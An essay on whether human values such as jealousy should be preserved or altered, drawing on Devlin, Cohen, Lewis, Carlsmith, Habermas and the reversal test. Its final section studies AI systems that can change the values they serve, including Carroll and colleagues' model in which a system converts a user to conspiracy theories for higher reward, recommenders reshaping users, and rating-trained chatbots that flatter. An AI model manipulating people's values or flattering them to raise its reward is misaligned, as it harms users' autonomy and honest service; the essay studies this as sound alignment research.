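The English judge Patrick Devlin thought that a change in morals could damage a whole society. In 1957, a British government committee recommended that the law stop punishing men for having sex with each other in private. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*, that shared moral beliefs hold a society together as its government does. He concluded that a society may use the law to protect its morality, as it uses the law against treason. He would have identified the shared morality by asking what twelve ordinary jurors could agree on after discussion.

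If Devlin is right, people who have the treatment may harm everyone, including themselves. Hart answered that Devlin had produced no evidence for his claim. A society probably needs some shared rules, such as those against violence and theft, but it doesn't follow that it will fall apart if people change their minds about sex. Devlin might have meant that a society with different morals is a different society. In that case, every change in morals would destroy a society by definition, and there would be no reason to fear it. England and Wales legalised private sex between men over 21 in 1967, and English society changed but did not collapse.

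Devlin's claim is more plausible for small groups. Twenty people who meet because they share a view of marriage may have little left in common if most of them give it up. A country also has courts, roads and usually a common language. But small groups rarely make the law. In a town where most people had been treated, Devlin's argument would support protecting the majority's easygoing view of marriage, and the jurors might find Helen's jealousy intolerable.

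### The people who want the treatment

Banning the treatment would also harm people. Maria, who asked a clinic to remove her jealousy, would have to keep living with it. If Helen's life goes worse when her central desires are frustrated, then Maria's does too, and on the comparative definition of harm, someone would have to weigh Helen's loss against Maria's.

Sparrow discusses a similar objection from hearing parents who want a perfect implant. He answers that the two sides don't face the same danger, because the implant might cause Deaf culture to die out, while hearing culture would be safe without it. He adds that parents have a weaker claim to technology they want the government to develop than to technology that already exists. Helen could likewise argue that her tradition may end if the treatment spreads, while people like Maria would merely go on as they are without it.

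This point is fair about cultures but less convincing about people. Maria might feel jealous every day for forty years, while Helen might find another congregation ten miles away. The comparison also favours any endangered tradition, whatever its merits. Duelling depended on enough gentlemen taking insults to their honour seriously, so its defenders could have complained that they would lose a whole code while their opponents would lose nothing.

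Under Feinberg's definition, the two sides are also unequal, but the difference favours Maria. A ban would forcibly stop her from altering her own mind, and she has a stronger claim over it than Helen does. Feinberg also accepted the old legal maxim that nobody wrongs a person by doing what she has agreed to, so the clinic doesn't wrong Maria. Her agreement doesn't settle whether the clinic wrongs Helen. But it would wrong Helen only if it violated one of her rights, and it is hard to think of one that it violates when adults choose freely for themselves.

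Helen can therefore be harmed, in the comparative sense, without having a right to prevent the harm. She has a right to stop anyone from treating her without her consent, and a strong claim to stop strangers from treating her young daughter. She can reasonably ask an employer not to require the treatment. She could also use Sparrow's argument about public money to object if her taxes paid for research into the drug, although a government might answer that jealousy makes many people miserable and sometimes leads to violence.

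Her case against the treatment would be strongest if people took it for a trivial reason, such as fashion, and the last congregation of its kind in the country closed as a result. She could then lose much more than any of them gained. Even so, a law that kept them jealous for her sake would use their minds to preserve something they no longer wanted to take part in.

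## Whether existing human values should be preserved

Suppose everyone in Helen's town, including Helen, freely chooses the jealousy treatment and nobody regrets it. Believers could no longer complain of harm, but some people would still think the world had lost something valuable. To defend that view, they would need an argument that doesn't depend on anyone being worse off.

### Cohen's conservatism

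In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and could now destroy it and reuse the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve, someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should tell him to go ahead. Cohen would disagree, because that treats *David* as a mere container for beauty and ignores the value of this particular statue, which he called particular value. He distinguished it from personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to somebody, as a wedding dress does for the woman who wore it.

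The bias has limits. To use invented numbers, if *David* is worth 100 and the bias adds 20, destroying it for the sake of *Eve* is justified only if *Eve* is worth more than 120. Harry (2007) notes in *The Truth in Conservatism* that Cohen declined to say how much weight his principle should have in practice. But Cohen did think that justice always outweighs the bias, and that people should regret what they lose even when they are right to replace it.

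Cohen applied the idea to human nature, considering a genetic change that would eliminate envy. He said he wouldn't want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they help make human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

Cohen's argument for keeping human nature doesn't require it to be better than the alternatives. As Pugh and colleagues point out, if people had evolved differently, Cohen would have had the same reason to keep that other nature.

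### Whether a motive can be irreplaceable

Jealousy is a state of individual minds, not a single object like a statue. Helen's jealousy will end when she dies, whether or not the clinic exists. Pugh and colleagues raise a similar problem about human nature. Only particular people exist, and future people don't exist yet, so it isn't clear what anyone would be preserving in them.

Cohen thought that All Souls, his college at Oxford, shouldn't become a better research centre if that meant it would no longer be All Souls. A defender of Cohen could answer that a college isn't a single object either, and that it outlives all its members.

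One way to check whether people value something as a particular thing is to imagine that it disappears and an exact copy later replaces it. A perfect copy of *David* would not be the statue that Michelangelo carved. But if jealousy disappeared for a century and a drug then brought back exactly the same feeling, it would be odd to call this a mere copy. People who want to keep jealousy therefore seem to value a kind of feeling rather than a particular thing.

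The marriage tradition in Helen's congregation does better on this check. Each couple learned it from older couples, and people who revived it from books a century later would lack that connection. So Cohen's argument gives a stronger reason to preserve traditions than to preserve the feelings that support them.

Historical significance may explain much of the appeal of Cohen's examples. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo finishes *Eve* and immediately wants to destroy it to make something better. This seems much less bad than destroying *David*, although *Eve* also exists and is beautiful. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) makes the related point that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a kind of value. They could then agree that *David* should be preserved, because it is worth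 more.

In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) argues that we have reason to keep things because people are attached to them, and breaking those attachments is painful. This is plausible for wedding dresses, but it can't explain what would be wrong in a town where a treatment had painlessly removed everyone's attachment to the old kind of marriage.

A valuable thing can change and still be preserved. All Souls installed electricity and remained the same college, but it would lose part of its identity if it turned its chapel into a gym. Pugh and colleagues call acceptable change "organic", and admit that the idea is hard to define. They also imagine a husband, Charles, whose extreme envy is ruining his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug to reduce the envy. He gives up part of his nature to keep something he values more, and Cohen's principle seems to support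 him. A drug that calmed violent jealousy could be acceptable for the same reason. A drug that left a whole population unable to feel any jealousy would be more like turning the chapel into a gym, because part of what people are would be lost.

### Lewis on choosing values for others

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with the power to choose the values of everyone who came after it. He worried more about who would decide what people felt than about the loss of any one feeling.

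C. S. Lewis starts from the claim that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. The owners of aeroplanes can refuse to carry you, and an air force can bomb you. Contraception and selective breeding give the living power over people who don't exist yet. If one generation could give its descendants whatever values it liked, all later generations would be weaker, however good the machines they inherited. Even within that generation, a small group would make the decisions, so a few hundred people would rule billions.

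Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought they used to pass on values that they themselves had to obey. He called these values the Tao, a Chinese word for "the way", and believed that the world's great traditions shared them. He compared the old kind of teacher to a bird teaching its young to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

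Lewis called the people who would design values the Conditioners. They would know how to produce any kind of conscience and would have to choose which kind. He argued that their sense of duty couldn't guide them, because they would also be deciding whether people should go on having it: "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." They couldn't appeal to the survival of the species either, since they could make people stop caring about that. They would have only their impulses left, which depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather. Lewis concluded that humanity's final victory over nature would leave everyone subject to a few people's natural impulses.

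Lewis allowed for values to develop. He thought a reformer could legitimately change a tradition from within, as a great poet changes a language, by showing that one of its rules conflicts with a deeper one. For example, a priest might argue that constant suspicion betrays the trust that a marriage vow calls for. Lewis objected to reformers who set aside all inherited values and demand a justification for each.

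### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Lewis in a 2024 essay, *On the abolition of man*. He takes the argument seriously because advanced AI might give some people living now something like the Conditioners' power. But he thinks Lewis fails to distinguish between different ways of influencing others.

He imagines Alice, who cares only about making paper clips, and Bob, who loves joy and beauty. If you broke into Alice's house and rewired her brain to make her like Bob, you would override what she wanted. But creating Bob instead of Alice would override nobody's wishes, and Bob would be glad to exist. Most of our influence on distant generations is like creating Bob, because what we do now affects who will be born.

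Lewis might say that Bob is still a slave, because someone else decided what he would want. Carlsmith answers that Bob can think for as long as he likes, and that nobody is threatening or chaining him. If you learned today that a powerful being had created you because you would come to have your present goals, you would be just as free to quit your job as you were before.

Carlsmith also argues that if there were no Tao, Lewis's reasoning would condemn ordinary parents. A small child has few settled values for her parents to respect, so when they teach her to share, they partly decide what she will care about. Lewis would say that there is a Tao, but Carlsmith points out that even if its absence would be frightening, that isn't evidence that it exists.

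Carlsmith's most important reply is to Lewis's claim that the Conditioners would have no values left to guide them. If you could make yourself love cruelty, you could still refuse, because you hate cruelty now and the change would lead to more of it. Lewis would object that you are then using your hatred of cruelty to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith accepts that people have to judge themselves by their own values, but doesn't think this makes their decisions confused. He adds that, strictly, you would be using your present values to choose between possible future ones.

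This seems right, and it defeats Lewis's claim that the Conditioners could act only on impulse. They could know exactly how their values arose and still act on them. But the worry about power remains, because Conditioners with firm and terrible values might do more damage than impulsive ones. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, none of whom would complain.

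He therefore thinks humanity should become much wiser and fairer before making permanent choices of this kind. But he doesn't think leaving future values to chance is always better, since unguided nature also produced smallpox and dementia.

### Designers and the children they design

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried about a smaller version of the same power, that of parents over one child. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that genetic design would make parents and children unequal in a new way. A teenager can argue with how her parents raised her and reject some of it, but she can't do the same with a genetic choice they made before she was born, and she can never make such a choice for them. Habermas feared she might not see herself as the sole author of her own life. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume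 the child would agree.

The usual reply to Habermas is that parents already shape their children. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) mention parents' choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, the mother's diet and the child's upbringing. Habermas can answer that a child can later challenge her upbringing. But she can't easily undo all of it, since her parents also influenced her first language and how readily she trusts people. She also can't challenge the genes she gets by chance, and genetic design differs from chance in that someone intended the result.

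That intention could matter even if Carlsmith is right that it leaves the child free. A woman who knew her parents had chosen her to be incapable of jealousy might feel they had decided something about her marriage. How much she should mind depends partly on how much control they had. At present, choosing among five embryos could change a trait like jealousy only slightly, so most of her character would still depend on chance and experience.

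A person whose parents chose her embryo from several can't complain that they changed her, because choosing an embryo doesn't change anyone. She could still object to how they saw their role as parents, but that is an objection to their attitude, not to anything they took from her.

### What human beings value as human beings

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond those of any human today. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that many things are valuable to us because we are human, and that radically enhanced beings might rightly not care about them. If we became such beings, we would lose what matters to us now, even if our lives were good by our new standards.

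In later work he used sport to explain this. A spectator can admire a marathon runner partly because she can imagine running as he does, only better. A machine that covers the distance faster doesn't interest her in the same way. Similarly, if nobody could feel jealous, people could follow the plot of *Othello* and understand why Othello kills his wife, but they might be unable to imagine themselves in his place.

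People like Lucy, who grew up in the commune, already feel very little jealousy, so losing it wouldn't be a radical enhancement for one person. The effect Agar describes would occur only if nearly everyone lost it.

An example from Bostrom and Ord counts against Agar's argument, although they use it to make a different point. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature, music or humour. By Agar's reasoning, it would have had grounds to refuse, because its descendants would no longer care about what it valued. Agar can consistently accept this, since he thinks values depend on the species. But then his argument gives people today a reason to stay as they are without showing that the world would be worse if they changed.

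The American bioethicist Leon Kass thought people could sometimes recognise a serious wrong without being able to explain it. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), he argued that the disgust many people felt at human cloning might express a deep wisdom. Cohen relied on a similar reaction when he called a man who gradually replaces his flesh with perfect artificial parts "ghastly". The standard objection is that people have also felt disgust at interracial marriage and homosexuality. Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people have come to accept things that once repelled them. Disgust may be a reason to look harder for an objection, but it can't show that there is one.

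Kass is a political conservative as well as an opponent of enhancement. *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* describes an argument that these positions don't fit together well. Conservatives tend to think that people are selfish and envious by nature and that moral education can't do much to change this. Some critics say that if this is true, conservatives should welcome a technology that could make people less selfish and envious.

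### The reversal test

People may prefer human nature as it is simply because they are used to it. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep theirs and 6 per cent chose the reliable one.

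Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect status quo bias. When people think increasing some trait would be bad, we ask them whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. This would be a surprising coincidence, so they owe an explanation. Without one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

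The test exposed a gap in *Beyond Therapy*, a report on enhancement by a US presidential council that Kass chaired. The council listed possible problems with much longer lives, but said it wouldn't want shorter ones either. It denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but didn't explain why a change in either direction would be worse.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes meet the challenge. Making everyone four inches taller would bring few benefits, and people would have to replace a lot of clothes and furniture. Evolution may have set some traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, at about the right level. A change may also be too risky, although they point out that when the results are uncertain, they could also be unexpectedly good.

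### More jealousy or less

Helen thinks it would be bad for people to become less jealous. If a clinic offered to make everyone more jealous, she would probably object to that too. She therefore has to explain why the present level should be about right.

Jealousy's evolutionary origin gives us little reason to preserve it. Jealousy may have helped our ancestors keep their partners and avoid raising other people's children, but, as Pearce argued about anxiety and envy, a trait can spread without making anyone's life better. Contraception and paternity tests have also changed the risks jealousy could protect people from.

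She could give a better answer by pointing to the risks. Nobody knows whether couples would stay committed for decades without any fear of losing each other. She could also argue that people with much less jealousy might not mind betrayal, and that people with much more would read each other's messages. This explains why some middle level of jealousy could be best, but not why today's level should be.

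Even if today's level of jealousy isn't best, it doesn't follow that people should eliminate jealousy. Suppose jealousy runs from 0 to 10, the average is 5, and marriages would go best at 4. Suppose also that the quality of marriages falls by 1 point when jealousy is one step away from 4, and by 16 points when it is four steps away. Reducing jealousy from 5 to 4 would then gain a point, but reducing it to 0 would lose 15. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive for large changes like this. The test also doesn't show which direction would be an improvement, and because it covers only consequences, it can't establish whether anyone has a right to make the change.

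The double reversal test is a stronger version of the reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, so people undergo a permanent treatment that cancels its effect. Years later the poison disappears, and their intelligence begins to rise above its original level. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to stop this. But if the rise is good in that case, it is hard to see why the same treatment would have been bad without the poison.

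The jealousy case may be different. Suppose a pollutant threatened to make everyone more jealous, and people received a permanent treatment to cancel its effect. When the pollutant disappeared, they would become less jealous than ever before. Helen might well want to restore her old level of jealousy, which wouldn't be absurd in the way that poisoning the water would be. Maria would be delighted and do nothing. The double test shows that most people want more intelligence for its benefits, but it can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about whether less jealousy is a benefit.

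### When the change alters the judge

Someone who wants to preserve existing values could object that the reversal test doesn't work for values. More intelligent people would still want to cure diseases, so we can ask whether greater intelligence would help them do that. But changing people's values also changes the standard they use to judge the result.

Suppose everyone gives 10 points to their own level of jealousy and one point less for each step away from it. A woman at level 5 gives 10 to level 5, and 9 to levels 4 and 6. A woman at level 2 gives 10 to level 2, and 9 to levels 1 and 3. Each thinks that any change would make things worse. The test depends on it being a coincidence that people find their own level best, and here it isn't one. But that doesn't show that either woman is right, because each would have been just as satisfied if she had started at a different level.

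If there is a right amount of jealousy, at least one of the women is mistaken, and neither can tell which from her own approval. If there isn't, Carlsmith's reply to Lewis applies. Each woman can judge only by her current values, and she isn't making a mistake by using them.

Many people don't think their own level of jealousy is best. Maria thought hers was much too high, judging by other things she cared about, such as trust and peace of mind. She could expect to still care about those after the treatment, so she could apply the test to jealousy much as she would to intelligence. The objection is stronger for a value that a person uses to judge everything else. A devout woman who imagines a world where people care less about God will think it worse for that reason alone.

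Even for jealousy, the test compares the present level only with slightly higher or lower ones. People could therefore approve every small reduction and still end up at a level they would once have refused, as Maria might with her yearly doses.

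## Which values an AI should serve when it can change them

Each of Maria's yearly doses would change the feelings she used to judge the next one. An AI system can create a similar problem if it serves a person's values and can also change them. Suppose Helen's husband often lies to her about money, and she asks an AI system to help her feel satisfied with her marriage. The system could help the couple talk honestly. It could also spend six months persuading her that honesty about money doesn't matter much. Either approach might leave her satisfied, and the second might be easier.

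An AI system could change people's values without malfunctioning. If engineers tell it to satisfy people's values, and changing a value is easier than changing the world, it can follow the instruction by changing the value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar point about recommendation systems in *Human Compatible* (2019). A system rewarded for clicks can show people what they already like, or it can change them so that their clicks are easier to predict.

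### Gandhi and the pill

AI researchers often argue that an intelligent system would protect its own goals. In a popular example, which the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can see that the pill would lead him to kill them. Similarly, an AI system whose goal was to cure malaria would have a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal.

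A system with the goal of satisfying human values would not necessarily protect those values, because its goal refers to whatever people want. If the system makes people want something else, its goal stays the same. Dearnaley compares such a system to a person who aims to wear the latest fashions, and who changes her clothes every year without changing her aim. If she also edited a fashion magazine, she could meet that aim without buying new clothes, by announcing that next year's fashion was whatever she already owned.

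The argument about Gandhi would apply if engineers copied people's values into the system as they were on a particular day. The system would then judge every later change by those values. It would have no reason to talk Helen out of caring about honesty, but it would have reason to stop her from changing her mind on her own.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Engineers usually specify what an AI system should pursue with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The standard model has one reward function that never changes, while the paper's model has one for each state of mind the person could be in, and the system's actions can change that state of mind.

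If s is the situation, a is what the system does and θ is the person's state of mind, the total score over three steps is:

score = R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ(s₂, a₂, s₃)

Here R_θ is the rating the person would give a step while in state of mind θ. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use at each step, and that decision determines whose values the system serves.

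In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes or keeps him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state of mind. Before conversion, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100. After conversion, he rates it at +100 and being left alone at −100. Carroll and colleagues say the example is mathematically identical to another one, in which the person rates being left alone at +10 before any influence, so Bob should also rate being left alone at +10 before conversion.

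Now suppose the system adds up how Bob feels at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he hates the first step and loves the other two. Over only two steps, converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone 20. So the system converts Bob if it looks at least three steps ahead.

Carroll's team also proved a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can change permanently from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change, a system that counts feelings at each moment and looks far enough ahead will always make the change. For example, a conversion that lowered the score by 1,000 points at once and then added 1 point at every later step would make up the loss after 1,000 steps.

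### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system. Applied to three steps of Bob's life, they give these scores:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Leaving Bob alone | Converting Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
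| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how his mind develops | 30 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for one step only | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Bob the designer picks | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Bob who could result | Allowed | Forbidden |

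Real-time reward and final reward both favour conversion. Final reward favours it even over a single step, by 100 to 10, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. A recommendation system that maximises clicks resembles real-time reward, because it counts what the user wants at each moment. Many chatbots learn from people who rate answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward and may help to explain why chatbots flatter their users.

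Real-time reward can even favour something the person would reject in every state of mind. Suppose a woman rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but influence makes her so cheerful that she rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. She would rather be left alone both before and after the influence. Over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The rule assumes that her ratings before and after are on the same scale, as Helen's had to be when she weighed her present self against her treated self.

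A defender of real-time reward might say that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate it at −1,000 instead of −100. But the converted Bob could then raise his own rating to +1,000, and the two could keep giving more extreme ratings indefinitely.

Initial reward leaves Bob alone, but only because he started out unconverted. If engineers had recorded his ratings after he converted, the system would keep him a believer. Asking him again each year wouldn't help, since he would say he was happy as he was. Initial reward can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The system keeps encouraging him because it still uses the ratings he gave at the start.

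Natural shifts reward takes into account the ways Bob would have changed by himself. But Derek wouldn't have changed by himself, so this objective also makes him an unhappy poet. Nor does it reward the system for helping people improve faster than they would have alone. Constrained real-time reward protects Derek by forbidding the system to alter how anyone's mind develops. But this would also rule out a good tutor or a therapy chatbot, and in most of the paper's examples, the system is only allowed to do nothing.

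Myopic reward covers only the next step, so the system has no incentive to convert Bob for the sake of later reward. But some harmful influence earns reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader less trusting tomorrow, and a myopic system counts only the click. YouTube experimented with optimizing for longer-term results partly to avoid this problem. But a system that optimizes further ahead may learn to make people addicted. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. If it picks each video by predicting how long the whole visit will last, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it will tend to learn long-term plans even though it chooses only one video at a time.

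Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right version of Bob, which is the question the other objectives were supposed to answer.

The most cautious objective is ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable"). It allows a plan only if every version of the person who could result would rate the plan at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the allowed plans, it rules out any that could be improved for one version without making things worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both of them, and Taylor now, think either career is better than staying stuck. The system may therefore push Taylor towards either one.

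For Bob, ParetoUD allows only inaction. Because every person Bob could become has a veto, the rule also has the odd consequence of letting a system do less for people the more it is able to change them. A weak system can turn Bob into only a few different people, but a very powerful one might be able to turn him into a saint, a fanatic or a man who cares only about stamps, and it would have to find a plan that all of them preferred to inaction.

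### Bob and Diana

Diana's example uses the same numbers as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. After exercising, she rates it at +100 and is glad the trainer bothered her.

Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on their ratings can do both, because the ratings are the same. Carroll and colleagues think this may be a deep limit on such rules. They accept the objection that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the system lied, but doubt that engineers could collect every relevant fact and build it into the ratings for every situation a system might face.

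The missing facts are mostly the ones that tests of legitimate change ask about. Diana can ignore a nudge, and it doesn't mislead her. Bob's conversion probably depends on false claims. (Nudging Diana isn't obviously right either, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace.)

*Constructive Alignment* has the same problem. After his conversion, Bob would look back on it with satisfaction, so it would pass Kanwal and Tran's main rule, just as Joan's would. Only the paper's separate limits on manipulation could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because those limits concern how the system influences people, not only how people rate the result.

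Carroll's team is cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without any theory of how to do it. That is true, but a friend usually helps one person at a time and can't choose what that person will become. Carroll's team suggests that if no available action is clearly good for every person a user might become, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

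### Moral judgements that change within two weeks

All eight objectives require knowing how Bob would rate things on a given day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady such ratings are. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. People took part in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks and made 60 choices in each. Six of the choices came up twice in every session.

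On these repeated choices, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when both patients had several things in their favour. The results come from 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed attention checks. More than 1,400 had started, so those who stayed may have been unusually careful.

Some of these changes were probably noise. A participant with a 90% chance of choosing a particular patient will choose the other one about a tenth of the time, even if her values never change. But some participants seem to have changed how they decided, relying on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become bored.

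If a person's answers vary only because of noise, an AI system should average all of them, because the errors will tend to cancel out. If her values have changed, the average will include views she no longer holds, so the system should rely on her recent answers. Keswani and colleagues stress that one can't tell from choices alone how or why someone has changed.

They also found that relying on old answers can make predictions less accurate. When they trained simple AI models to predict people's choices, the error rate was 5 to 16 per cent higher for people whose answers and ways of deciding were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, predictions also got worse over time. This happened within two weeks, so a system that relied on someone's answers from ten years ago could do much worse.

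A system that talks with people can also change the values it is meant to measure. Rahman and colleagues found that even a short chat could briefly shift people's priorities, so a chatbot that measured people's values right after a conversation would partly be measuring its own effect.

### Dearnaley's argument about drift

Real changes in values can add up, whereas noise tends to cancel out. Dearnaley imagines a society in which superintelligent AI has correctly learned what people want and helps them get it, even when they want to change themselves. After each change, the system adjusts to people's new values, which then influence the next change.

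He argues that most people could support every step after careful thought, yet the steps could still lead to values that people today would reject as barely human. He calls this mutation or drift and puts the chance of something like it at roughly 50 per cent, though he doesn't base that number on a calculation.

Biology currently limits how much a fashion can change what people want. In one of Dearnaley's examples, society decides for no good reason that everyone should love blue cheese. People who found it disgusting might pretend for a few years, but their children would still be born with ordinary human tastes. With genetic engineering, people could make themselves love it and pass the taste on. Blue cheese is harmless, but people could use the same technology to alter their children's inclination to be faithful or how much they cared about strangers.

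Several people who discussed the argument with Dearnaley doubted it, some because they expected a superintelligent system to foresee the drift and prevent it. He replies that a system aligned with living people has no reason to favor their ancestors' wishes, just as a company shouldn't go on making what its customers wanted fifty years ago. This seems right about a system that serves only present wishes. Intelligence would help it predict the drift, but whether it acted on the prediction would depend on whose wishes it served. People could ask it to protect them from the drift, but they would have to ask while they still objected to it.

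Another reader suggested that values change mainly when people discover inconsistencies in them, so they would stop changing once people had resolved the inconsistencies. Dearnaley answers that values also change as arbitrarily as fashions in skirt length. Both kinds of change clearly happen, and nobody knows which would matter more once people could edit their own values.

### A random walk

A random walk shows how small changes can add up. Represent a society's values by a point, and suppose that every change moves the point one unit in a random direction. Each step adds 1 to the average squared distance from the start, because it is as likely to lead back as further away. After n steps:

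typical distance = √n

The typical distance is therefore 10 units after 100 steps and 20 after 400. Suppose also that people accept any change of one unit from their own values but reject values more than five units away. Each generation would accept the next step, but after about 25 steps the society would typically be five units from its founders' values, the limit of what they would accept.

Slower change would only delay this. At one step a year, the society would typically be 10 units away after a century, and at one step every ten years it would take a thousand years to get that far.

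A pull back towards the start makes a much bigger difference. Suppose that before each step, something moves the point a tenth of the way back. This multiplies the squared distance by 0.81, and the step then adds 1. If d is the typical distance, it settles where:

d² = 0.81d² + 1

This gives a d² of about 5.3 and a d of about 2.3. The society would never stop changing, but it would usually stay within five units of its founders' values.

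Real changes in values aren't random steps of equal size. People who campaigned against slavery had reasons, and a series of well-reasoned steps could lead to better values. Founders might also reject later values only because they didn't understand them, so a society hasn't necessarily gone wrong just because its values have moved far from where they began. Dearnaley isn't sure whether values would settle, swing back and forth or keep drifting. The example supports the narrower claim that values can move far from where they began even if people approve of each step.

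### Who chooses the starting point

Someone has to choose the starting point that a society is pulled back towards, and how strong the pull should be. If the rulers of a slave-trading country had chosen the starting point in 1700, the pull would have kept pulling later generations back towards slavery. If the pull moved the society halfway back before each step, its typical distance from the starting point would settle at about 1.2, and values could hardly change.

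Dearnaley thinks it would be presumptuous to start from the values that people hold just before superintelligent AI arrives, because people today still have plenty of prejudices. Averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived would give a great deal of weight to views from before modern science, since only about one in fourteen of those people is alive now. That average would also be hard to work out, because nobody knows what people in North America valued during the last ice age, for example. A moving average of recent values would be easier to find, but it would only slow the drift in values, because the average would drift too.

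Dearnaley prefers to rely on what evolution has given nearly everyone, such as pleasure in happy children, kittens and gardens, and a strong aversion to anything that might wipe out humanity. This avoids favouring one culture. But evolution has also given people jealousy and the capacity to see their enemies as less than human, which he would like to alter. He therefore needs some other standard to decide which parts of human nature to start from.

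### Values without the influence of AI

Designers could instead ask what people would value if AI had never influenced them. This applies the natural shifts objective to a whole society, and it would let values develop without AI directing them.

Estimating what would have happened without a system's influence could work for a narrow system over a short time. For example, a company could compare people who use its recommendation system with similar people who see the same posts in date order. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have made several attempts at such estimates, although it is often unclear what "doing nothing" means.

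A whole society would have no comparison group. If AI systems had cured most diseases and taken over most jobs, people without AI would have had different careers, families and lifespans, and would have come to value different things as a result. If they had banned AI, they would probably also be more cautious than everyone else. Dearnaley points out that even chess programs have changed how people think about chess.

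The values people held just before superintelligence would at least be on record, in books, videos and surveys. But those people would have had little reason to think about questions that arose later, such as whether a copy of someone's mind on a computer can inherit her house.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. "Extrapolated" refers to working out these wishes, and "coherent" means the system should act on them where they agree. He intended this as a starting point for deciding what to do next, not as a permanent rule.

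The proposal handles Bob and Diana better than a rule that uses only their ratings. Assuming the conspiracy theories are false, Bob wouldn't believe them if he knew more, so his enthusiasm after being converted wouldn't count. Diana might well want the nudge if she were rested and thinking clearly. If Helen had become content with her husband's lies only because she didn't know how much money he had lost, the system would have to discount her contentment too.

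Knowledge won't settle every case, though. Helen and Maria could know everything there is to know about the jealousy treatment and still want different things. If each became more like the person she wished she were, Helen would be more devoted to her vow and Maria less possessive, which could leave them further apart. (How an AI system could serve both of them is a separate problem.)

It is also hard to give people the benefit of experience without changing the standard by which they judge it. A system could try to predict what someone would think of a thing once they had experienced it. That would work for an unfamiliar food but not for heroin, because someone who had become addicted might want more of it, and it might not work for the jealousy treatment.

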